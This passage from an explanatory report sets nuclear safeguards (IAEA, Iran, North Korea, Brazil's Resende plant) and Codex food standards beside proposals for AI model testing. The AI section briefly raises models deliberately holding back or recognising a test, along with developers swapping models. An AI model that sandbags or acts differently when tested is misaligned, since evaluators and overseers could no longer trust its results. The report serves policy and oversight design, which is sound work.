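| Comprehensive, with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | None |
| Older type, for specified items | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
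| Treaty party with no comprehensive agreement in force | 3 | None |

The IAEA calls the top grade the "broader conclusion" because it also covers material the state might not have declared. For 2025, the number of states with this grade was again 75, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

The 15 states without a conclusion have so little nuclear material that an old protocol exempts them from most duties and suspends the IAEA's right to inspect them. The agency drew conclusions for all such states for 2023, but then stopped because it had no sound way of checking. Nothing suggests that these countries had done anything wrong. The IAEA also withheld the broader conclusion from Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some material, although it found nothing concerning. The EU regretted this but didn't dispute it.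 When an inspectorate withholds its top grade from a sympathetic country for lack of evidence, it is easier to believe when it does the same to an unpopular one.

AI institutes could grade their findings in a similar way. A reader would then know whether the testers had examined the final model with its protections removed, had seen only an earlier version, or had too little access to conclude anything.

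### Inspectors report and governments decide

Inspectors and analysts belong to the IAEA's secretariat, which reports what it found and what it couldn't check. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, authorise force.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material, if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board made this finding about Iran on 12 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and also found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material. A state therefore gains little legally by shutting inspectors out. Developers who withhold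 a model from an AI institute face no similar consequence, although the institute could at least publish that it had been unable to test the model.

The division of labour makes it easier for inspectors to report an inconvenient result, since they don't have to recommend a punishment, but it doesn't take politics out of the process. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Russia, China and Iran complained that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

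This complaint is slightly odd, because a vote of governments was always going to be political. But the two roles aren't completely separate. Grossi attended the indirect talks between Iran and the United States, the IAEA's largest funder, in February 2026 to advise on verification. India, Israel and Pakistan can also sit on the Board and judge whether other countries have kept their obligations under a treaty that these three have never joined.

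### Who can say no

The director general proposes inspectors, and a state can refuse any of them, or later withdraw its acceptance, without giving a reason. If it refuses so many that inspections suffer, the director general can take the matter to the Board. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group working there. Governments probably wouldn't have accepted compulsory inspection without some protection against people they regard as spies, but the rule also lets a state remove the inspectors who know its plants best.

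The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a much larger exemption. They need not accept safeguards at all. Each has volunteered some facilities, and the IAEA selects a few of them. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten facilities across the five countries.

In 1967 Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons opposed a clause in the draft treaty that would impose inspections only on countries without such weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history and treaty text. They feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American competitors were exempt. The United States responded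 by offering to open its own civilian plants to inspection, and the resulting agreement took effect in 1980.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that safeguards check a promise not to make nuclear weapons, which the five recognized nuclear-weapon states never made. Counting the plutonium at an American power station wouldn't show whether the United States has nuclear weapons. I think this answers the technical complaint well, but it doesn't address a government's objection to the treaty dividing states into two classes.

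An AI network could not use the same defence. The most capable models are the ones that most need testing, and they come from a handful of countries, so exempting those countries would leave little to inspect.

### What Iraq and North Korea hid

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq also had a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. Better accounting would not have exposed the programme, because Iraq chose what to declare. An AI institute that tests only the models a developer chooses to submit would likewise miss problems in the models it withholds.

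The IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that adopt it send the agency an expanded declaration that covers activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can go to more places, often at short notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Where a site holds secrets, they work under a procedure called managed access. By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. Adoption is voluntary, and Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among the states without one.

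The protocol proved useful while Iran applied it provisionally. On visits in 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, according to Grossi's June 2025 statement to the IAEA Board.

In North Korea, IAEA inspectors did catch a discrepancy in what the country had declared. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, and so possibly had much more of it. American satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation, and testing that waste could have settled the question. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear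 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Board reported the case to the Security Council that April. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty just before it took effect, left the IAEA in 1994, announced its withdrawal from the treaty again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its neighbours and the great powers had a sound technical finding more than 13 years before the test, but could not agree on an effective response.

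### The spying scandal at UNSCOM

In 1991 the Security Council set up a separate inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and gave it intelligence, and Iraq repeatedly accused it of spying.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had left Iraq the month before, ahead of American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back. The Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999 with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees.

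UNSCOM had uncovered a great deal, including much of Iraq's biological weapons programme, and its findings remained true after the scandal, but Iraq now had a respectable reason to keep inspectors out. Intelligence can be valuable to an inspectorate, as the pictures of North Korea showed, and Findlay notes that the IAEA still analyses information from member states in extreme cases. The problem arises when inspectors pass information to intelligence agencies. The American AI institute's taskforce includes the National Security Agency, so a Chinese developer would have an obvious reason to refuse the institute access.

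### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding of non-compliance, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which insists that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

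Inspectors regained some of their access through diplomacy. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on the country's nuclear programme. It still let inspectors into undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones, until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

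Since then access has shrunk to a single site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, though Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June and September 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that it was the only place they inspected in the last quarter.

The IAEA estimates that when the first attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran had about ten significant quantities. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but they have not seen it for a year and a half. They also don't know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, near Isfahan, because they had to cancel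 their first visit when the attacks began. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

Iran argues that it can't resume normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its facilities again. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objects to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and has asked the IAEA to protect the information inspectors gather. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains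 and that inspectors have long been ready to return.

Iran's legal case is weak, and the country was already in non-compliance before it was bombed. But its argument will worry other governments too. A state that tells inspectors where its nuclear plants are has to trust that nobody will use the information to choose targets. Attacks on declared facilities make that trust harder to maintain, whether or not the attackers learned anything from the IAEA.

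An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not settle the matter. Grossi said complying with it would require inspections, but two days earlier an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit inspectors. The Board's September vote then sent Iran's case to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any resolution. In 2006 the same step led to UN sanctions, which both countries voted for.

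## How do nuclear inspectors check plants that hold trade secrets?

Iran fears that the information it gives inspectors will be used to bomb its nuclear plants. Owners of plants elsewhere worry mostly about competitors. A company that has spent decades perfecting a machine for enriching uranium doesn't want foreigners studying it, especially ones who may later work for a rival. Its government also worries that good drawings of the machine would help another country make a bomb.

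### What owners can keep to themselves

The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, obliges the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and to ask only for the minimum of information it needs. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text, which gives owners three quite practical protections:

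- A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises. Inspectors read them there and can come back to them, but the state never has to send a copy to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.
- A state can ask for a separate accounting area around a secret step in a process. Inspectors can then measure what goes in and what comes out without studying the step itself.
- On routine inspections, inspectors can visit only agreed "strategic points" and see the accounting and operating records. The IAEA chooses the points after examining the plant's design, so that together they give it enough information.

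Under the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a company that wants to withhold a document from the IAEA must identify the document, or the part it wants to withhold, and give its full reasons. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate. A state that wants to restrict access further because of unusual circumstances must work out an arrangement that still lets the IAEA do its job, and the IAEA's director general reports each arrangement to the Board.

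The Additional Protocol of 1997 let inspectors into many more buildings, including some that hold no nuclear material, so owners wanted more protection. Article 7 therefore provides for *managed access*. If a state asks, it and the IAEA agree on limits to an inspection that protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a weapon. In practice, a plant might cover equipment, switch off screens or lead inspectors along a fixed route. But the limits must not prevent the IAEA from giving "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on there.

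Governments bargained hard over details such as how much notice inspectors must give. Inspectors who are already on a site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The IAEA's staff had wanted no notice, Japan 24 hours and Egypt 48, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). Some of the reluctance was practical, because the inspectors' escorts may not have a key to a building that holds no nuclear material.

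Negotiators argued longer over new inspection techniques. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and others wanted each state to agree before inspectors used an unfamiliar method on its territory. Germany objected that some states would then face methods that others had refused, and proposed that the Board approve each technique once for all states. The negotiators largely adopted this and added a duty to consult the state. They required the state's agreement only when inspectors wanted to do more than take samples, look around and measure radiation at a place the state had never declared. Rosenthal and colleagues also record an Algerian proposal that inspectors take three of every environmental sample, one for the agency, one for the state and one in reserve in case the results conflict. The IAEA's staff replied that they already did so.

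### Keeping secrets in Vienna

Limits at the plant don't help much if the agency is careless with the information afterwards. Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" for confidential information, with rules for handling it, conditions in staff contracts and procedures for breaches. The Board endorsed the main rules in March 1997, two months before it approved the protocol. The committee that drafted the protocol had assumed governments would adopt the secrecy rules before the protocol or at the same time.

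Iran described the IAEA's confidentiality rules in a letter of complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency can't declassify it without the state's consent. Only the Board and those employees who need a piece of information for their work may have it. Employees must not pass on what they learn, even after they leave. When they leave, they confirm that they have no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to disclose or profit from what they know.

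Enforcement is the weak point. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee, and the director general can waive an official's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. But dismissal can't deter someone who has already retired. In its letter, Iran accuses Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, of repeated breaches, but Iran is an angry party and gives no details.

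Iran's other complaints are about governments and the press. As early as 2005, it protested that Western media published the director general's restricted reports before the Board met. By its count, more than 1,000 people had access to the website where the agency shares such reports, including diplomats who had left their posts. The complaint about leaks is fair, because journalists in Vienna routinely quote restricted reports within hours of their circulation. Iran also wanted the agency to publish only totals, and to get its agreement first. It has an obvious interest in vaguer reports, and totals alone would have made it much harder for other governments to judge how close its uranium was to weapons grade.

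These leaks mostly disclosed findings, which can embarrass a government but don't tell a competitor how to build anything. The worst known leaks of centrifuge technology came from industry. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took designs belonging to the European enrichment company Urenco and used them to start Pakistan's programme. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, was wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq. There is no comparable well-known case involving an IAEA inspector. That is some evidence that the rules work, though another reason may be that inspectors see much less than engineers do.

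### Inside a centrifuge hall

Centrifuge plants are the hardest case. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb usually about 90. A centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium, and the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into *cascades*, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

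The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Which one they make depends mainly on how the operator connects them, what goes in and how long they run. The valuable secrets are largely in the machine itself: the rotor, its materials and the bearings that let it spin so fast. An inspector can therefore learn a lot about whether a plant is making weapons-grade uranium by checking the pipes, without seeing a rotor.

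The owners of the technology and the inspectorates couldn't agree on whether inspectors should enter the halls at all. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disagreements delayed a model approach by more than a decade. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany worked one out with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, between 1980 and 1983. They considered keeping inspectors outside and watching the exits, but settled on *limited-frequency unannounced access*.

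Under this arrangement, inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where they weigh the cylinders of uranium entering and leaving the plant and check how enriched the contents are. They also ask to enter the halls without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Inside, they follow an agreed route and look for pipes, valves or connections that don't match the declared design. Operators can use the two hours to cover sensitive parts, but they would struggle to take apart an illicit cascade in that time. Inspectors are expected to make 4 to 12 of these unannounced visits a year to a plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the industry's measure of enrichment effort).

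A rough calculation shows how much this achieves. Making one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 kilograms of separative work if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. A significant quantity, the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb, is nearly 28 kilograms of this uranium, which takes about 5,400 kilograms of separative work. The whole plant could do that in two days. A more cautious operator might convert only 2 per cent of the machines, which would take about 98 days, or only about 25 if it fed them the plant's own 4 per cent enriched product.

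Suppose visits come at random and inspectors always notice a converted cascade while it is running. The chance that at least one visit falls within the period is then 1 − e^(−*nt*), where *n* is the number of visits a year and *t* the length of the period in years:

| Starting material | Time needed | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 98 days | 66% | 96% |
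| 4% enriched uranium | 25 days | 24% | 56% |

So visits to the hall would not be enough by themselves to catch an operator who worked quickly. But the operator would also have to hide the missing reactor fuel, some 750 kilograms of uranium, from the inspectors who weigh cylinders outside the hall. Since the 1990s, it would also have had to remove traces of highly enriched uranium, because a few particles on an inspector's wipe can reveal an operation long after it has ended.

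Bargaining continued after the agreement on the model. A former IAEA negotiator, interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, recalls still negotiating over the project with the Urenco countries and the United States in 1985.

### The covered machines at Resende

Brazil tested the arrangement in 2004. It was about to start an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and in April it stopped inspectors from seeing many of the centrifuge components. Brazil said its machines gave it a commercial advantage because they used two magnetic bearings where others used one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil wanted permanent covers because it reportedly feared that two hours would be too short to cover the machines before an unannounced visit. Brazil had refused to sign an Additional Protocol, so the two sides had to settle the matter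 under the older agreement.

The IAEA wanted to see more of the centrifuges to be sure nobody was diverting material. On a second visit, on 19 October, inspectors reportedly saw the pipes and valves, but other components stayed covered. They returned in mid-November to check the design, and on 25 November the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that ElBaradei was confident it would allow "credible inspections" and still protect what was commercially sensitive. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant.

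This compromise seems sensible because the inspectors had to determine where the uranium goes. They could learn little about that from the bearings, which affect how well a centrifuge runs.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published by the Wisconsin Project, argued that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuges came from. The Wisconsin Project, an American research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, pointed to evidence that Schaab, whom Brazil had arrested in December 1996, and other experts had helped Brazil. An inspector who saw the machines might have recognised a Urenco design. The suspicion may be wrong, but the covers made it impossible to check by looking. That was not necessarily a failure of the inspections, because inspectors are there to detect diversion, and a centrifuge built from stolen drawings can make legal reactor fuel. Someone trying to trace a smuggling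 network, however, would have needed to see what Brazil covered.

### The least revealing observation

The IAEA's practice suggests that inspectors should first define the question, then find the observation that answers it while revealing the least about everything else. At Resende, they needed to know whether the plant could be making weapons-grade uranium or losing material, and they could largely answer that from the pipes, the cylinders and the wipes.

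The rule can fail if the question is too narrow. At Tuwaitha in Iraq, inspectors had routine access only to the strategic points, so they confirmed the declared material without entering the buildings where the secret work was going on. Their findings were correct, but governments drew the wrong conclusion about Iraq from them.

Inspection can also fail if the site's owner controls the observation. In September 2015 the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work on explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iranian staff took the samples themselves while the agency monitored them. By then, satellite pictures had shown more than three years of demolition and rebuilding at the site. The laboratories found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to support a conclusion, and the IAEA reported that the earlier building work had seriously undermined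 its ability to verify what had happened. The delay probably did more damage than the use of Iranian staff to take the samples, which critics focused on, because even an expert with unlimited access in 2015 would have arrived after the demolition and rebuilding.

Samples can also reveal too much. A wipe taken to check for highly enriched uranium also picks up particles from the plant's ordinary production, and specialists can use them to work out which enrichment levels the plant has produced over the years. An inspectorate therefore has to limit what its laboratories report as well as what its inspectors see.

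### What this would mean for testing AI models

An AI developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. An institute can answer some of its questions without access to the weights.

To test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the institute could install a fixed set of tasks on a sealed machine inside the developer's system. The machine would send the tasks to the model, grade the answers and release only the success rate and a few agreed details. This would let the institute test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tasks in advance.

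Such a test would miss a good deal, because the testers couldn't adjust the prompts to draw out the model's abilities. They also couldn't retrain the model to see whether it was holding back, or look inside it for signs that it recognised the test. A low score would therefore show only that the model failed these tasks under these conditions. An institute that reported it as "the model can't do this" would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha.

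The testers would also need to know which model had answered. The two-hour rule works in a centrifuge hall because rearranging the pipes takes much longer than two hours. A developer can redirect questions to a weaker model in a fraction of a second, so an unannounced visit would be of little use by itself. It would be better to record a *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short code that changes if even one number changes and can't be used to reconstruct the model. The institute could witness the calculation when it tests the model and again after release, and matching codes would show that the files are the same.

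Models with matching files can still behave differently if the developer has changed the hidden instructions the model receives, the tools it can use or the filters around it. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the code even if the model behaves almost identically. The institute would therefore also have to test behaviour, for example by putting the same questions to both versions and comparing the answers.

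A third question is whether a model had already seen the test questions during training, which would inflate its score. Developers guard their training data almost as closely as the weights, partly for legal reasons. A search program on the sealed machine could compare the questions with the data and report only the number of matches. It would find exact copies easily and close paraphrases less reliably, and it would probably miss a question that someone had translated and discussed on a forum. It would also search only the data that the developer connected to it.

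## How does Codex turn company data into standards that trading rivals use?

The experts behind Codex food standards read studies that companies have paid for, most of them unpublished, and work out how much of a chemical people can safely eat. They don't inspect factories or run their own tests. Governments then decide how much of the chemical to allow in food, and exporting countries can cite that limit against an importer that wants a stricter one.

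### Governments and scientists

The governments in the Codex Alimentarius Commission usually meet once a year to adopt standards drafted by committees of their delegates. A member country hosts each committee. The United States hosts the committee on veterinary drugs, and China hosts those on pesticides and food additives. Delegates from 119 countries and the European Union attended the Commission's session in July 2026, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius*, a law firm's account of the meeting.

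The scientists sit on bodies separate from the Codex Commission. The UN's food agency (FAO) and its health agency (WHO) choose the members, who serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) assesses pesticides. Codex calls the scientists' job *risk assessment* and the governments' job *risk management*. The Commission can refuse to adopt a limit that JECFA proposes, but it can't change JECFA's estimate of a safe dose.

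### How a cattle drug got its limits

Codex spent more than ten years considering zilpaterol hydrochloride, which makes cattle put on more muscle before slaughter. The case shows how the system works and where it stalls.

A government first asks the relevant Codex committee to put a substance on its priority list, usually because a manufacturer wants a standard and has promised data. JECFA's secretariat publishes a call for data listing the studies its experts need. For a cattle drug, these include toxicity tests, studies of how the animal breaks the drug down and how quickly residues fall after the last dose, and a reliable laboratory method for detecting residues. The manufacturer, in this case Merck, sends in its studies, and an expert drafts an evaluation for all of JECFA to discuss.

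The experts usually look for the highest dose that had no harmful effect in animals and divide it by 100. They allow a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the *acceptable daily intake*, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For the weedkiller glyphosate, JMPR started from a long-term study in rats that found no effect at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day:

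*acceptable daily intake = 100 ÷ (10 × 10) = 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight*

Someone who weighs 60 kilograms could therefore eat 60 milligrams a day.

The factor of 100 is a convention, and the experts change it when they have better evidence. Merck had tested zilpaterol on people, so JECFA didn't need to allow for differences between species. But the lowest dose JECFA could use, 0.76 micrograms per kilogram, had caused a slight tremor. JECFA divided that dose by ten to allow for differences between people, and by another two because of the tremor. That gave about 0.04 micrograms per kilogram, or 2.4 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person.

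JECFA set this intake in 2013 but declined to propose residue limits because the data on liver and kidney were inadequate. It named the missing studies and proposed limits in 2015 after receiving more data. Food regulation specialist Leprêtre (2024) lists the limits that governments eventually adopted. The table applies them to the portions in JECFA's traditional model diet, which assumes that someone eats a lot of meat and offal every day.

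| Tissue | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Daily portion | Zilpaterol eaten (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 0.5 | 300 g | 0.15 |
| Liver | 3.5 | 100 g | 0.35 |
| Kidney | 3.3 | 50 g | 0.17 |
| Total | | 450 g | 0.67 |

The total is about 28 per cent of the acceptable intake. JECFA's own calculation was stricter because laboratories measure only zilpaterol, while the meat also contains its breakdown products, and because JECFA had to consider someone who eats a very large helping of liver at one meal.

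JMPR sets pesticide limits in a different order, starting with field trials in which farmers use as much of the pesticide as the label allows. It proposes a limit that covers the residues left in those trials, then checks whether people's diets would stay within the acceptable intake. Residues above the limit on an apple therefore suggest that a farmer misused the pesticide, but the apple may still be safe to eat. JMPR followed this process for 38 pesticides at its 2025 meeting (FAO/WHO, 2026).

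Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts* sets out an eight-step procedure for turning such a proposal into a standard. The Commission approves the work (step 1), the secretariat arranges a draft (step 2), governments and observers comment on it (step 3), and the committee revises it (step 4). The Commission first considers the draft at step 5. After a second round of comments and revision (steps 6 and 7), the Commission adopts the standard (step 8). Uncontroversial drafts can skip steps 6 and 7.

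Most drafts are uncontroversial. In 2023 the Commission adopted 426 pesticide limits in a single session without a vote, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session*. At the same session it needed two votes to adopt the three limits for zilpaterol.

### Who sees the company's studies

FAO and WHO staff and the assigned experts see the full studies, but the delegates who vote on the limits and the public do not. The experts publish long summaries with the doses, the effects and the reasons for their conclusions. A toxicologist can follow the argument but can't reanalyse the original data.

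The summaries could let a rival copy a company's pesticide and seek approval using the published evaluation instead of paying for its own studies. FAO's *Use of JMPR reports and evaluations by registration authorities* therefore tells regulators not to approve a product based on an evaluation unless the data's owner agrees or they have obtained the data with the owner's permission. FAO can't enforce this, so the company's protection depends on national law.

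American law makes much more public. Under the rules in EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, safety and efficacy studies on registered pesticides are open to the public, and companies can withhold only certain information, such as manufacturing processes and the identity of some added ingredients. Under a separate rule, the original company has exclusive use of its studies for a period, and a competitor that relies on them afterwards has to pay. A government can therefore let outsiders check a study without letting rivals use it for free.

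Codex's experts depend heavily on the honesty of companies, which choose the laboratories, pay them and see the results first. JECFA can ask for another study or refuse to set a limit, but it can't search a company's files. Published test protocols and laboratory inspections make cheating harder. Companies also have a good reason to cooperate, because without a Codex limit, an importing country can more easily turn away meat or grain that contains their product, and farmers who export may stop using the product.

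### What the World Trade Organization added

For Codex's first three decades, governments could ignore its standards without consequences. This changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) took effect. The agreement covers rules that protect human, animal and plant health, and names Codex as the source of international standards on food safety.

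If a country's food rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is lawful. A government that sets a stricter rule must support it with a risk assessment and may have to defend it before a WTO panel.

The European Union banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the EU had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. When the EU kept the ban, arbitrators let the United States retaliate with tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. The EU accepted the tariffs for a decade, then agreed to import more hormone-free beef instead. The SPS Agreement therefore made it expensive to reject the science behind a Codex standard, but a rich importer could afford to do so.

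The Appellate Body also softened the rule a little. A country that complains about a stricter limit must first make a plausible case against it, and can't simply point out that the limit differs from Codex's. A losing country has also been able to avoid a ruling more easily since December 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments. If the country appeals, the case stays unresolved because nobody can hear the appeal.

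Countries raise most disagreements in the WTO's SPS committee and never take them to a panel. In the committee, an exporter can ask an importer to explain its rule in front of the other members. *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that the committee dealt with 78 issues in November 2026, most of which had come up before.

### Three votes on growth promoters

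Codex members try to reach consensus and vote only when they can't. The Commission rejected standards for growth hormones in beef in 1991, but adopted them in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The United States could then cite the standards at the WTO, and the panel in the beef case held that the size of the majority made no difference.

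In 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

The zilpaterol votes of 2023 were less close. In 2022, delegates had agreed on the risk assessment but not on what to do about it, according to University of Reading notes on that year's session. The Commission's chair, Steve Wearne, then consulted about 90 members and heard no new scientific objections. At the 2023 session, nearly everyone accepted JECFA's work, including Thailand, though it worried about people who eat types of offal that had no residue limit.

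The EU, China, Russia and several others still opposed adoption. Britain proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade in such meat only "on the basis of mutual agreement". The American delegates replied that this was true of all trade and that the note would devalue the standard. The EU suggested advancing the limits to step 8, the last step, and holding them there. Neither idea won enough support. The Commission moved the limits to step 8 by 86 votes to 51 and adopted them by 88 to 49, with 11 abstentions each time.

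The majority included countries that don't allow zilpaterol. Leprêtre reports that some developing countries wanted a limit so they could check imported meat, and that others thought their farmers might use the drug one day.

American officials and farm groups saw the result as a victory for science. USDA described it as a vote to "respect and defend the scientific basis of Codex decision-making". Pork Business' *U.S. Secures Positive Outcomes at Codex Meeting* also praised the result and mentioned continued access to foreign markets. Critics reply that a vote can't establish a safe dose, and that a standard that a third of voters reject is hardly international.

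For zilpaterol, the critics' first point is wrong, because the delegates weren't voting on the safe dose. They disagreed about whether consumer safety should be the only consideration. The ractopamine vote, won by a majority of two, is harder to defend, because voting did nothing to strengthen the evidence on safety. JECFA had relied partly on a study of six healthy men, one of whom dropped out with a racing heart, and the EU's food safety agency said in 2009 that the study was too weak to support an acceptable intake.

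The votes don't seem to have driven any members away. The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine and stayed in Codex. In 2026 the EU became chair of a working group on new kinds of food, with the United States as one of the co-chairs. No WTO panel has ever ruled on ractopamine, so the 2012 vote may have had less effect than the fight over it would suggest.

### "Other legitimate factors"

Codex has had a rule for such disputes since 1995. Its statement on the role of science requires standards to rest on scientific evidence, but also lets members consider "other legitimate factors" that matter for consumers' health or fair trade. Later criteria limit these factors to concerns that countries can accept worldwide, or across the region for regional standards. A European delegation therefore can't block a limit just because Europeans dislike hormone-treated beef.

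JECFA assesses only the risk to people who eat the meat, so its assessments don't cover animal welfare. Merck suspended American sales of its zilpaterol product in 2013 after reports of lame cattle. A government might consider those reports a good reason to oppose the drug, even if the meat is safe to eat.

If members agree on safety and disagree only on other matters, the statement lets dissenters "abstain from acceptance" of a standard without blocking it. Codex abolished its formal acceptance procedure in 2005, so it's unclear what abstaining now achieves beyond recording a country's view. Members have tried to write guidance on using the statement, including a decision tree for chairs, but paused the work in 2023 until the chairs had more experience.

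### Glyphosate and the companies' influence

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of WHO, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 JMPR concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. WHO was involved in both assessments, which seemed to contradict each other.

The two bodies partly answered different questions. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while JMPR assesses whether it is likely to at the doses people get from food. JMPR couldn't rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. But the two bodies also used different evidence. The cancer agency considers only publicly available research, but JMPR also had the companies' unpublished studies, so outsiders couldn't fully check why JMPR was less worried.

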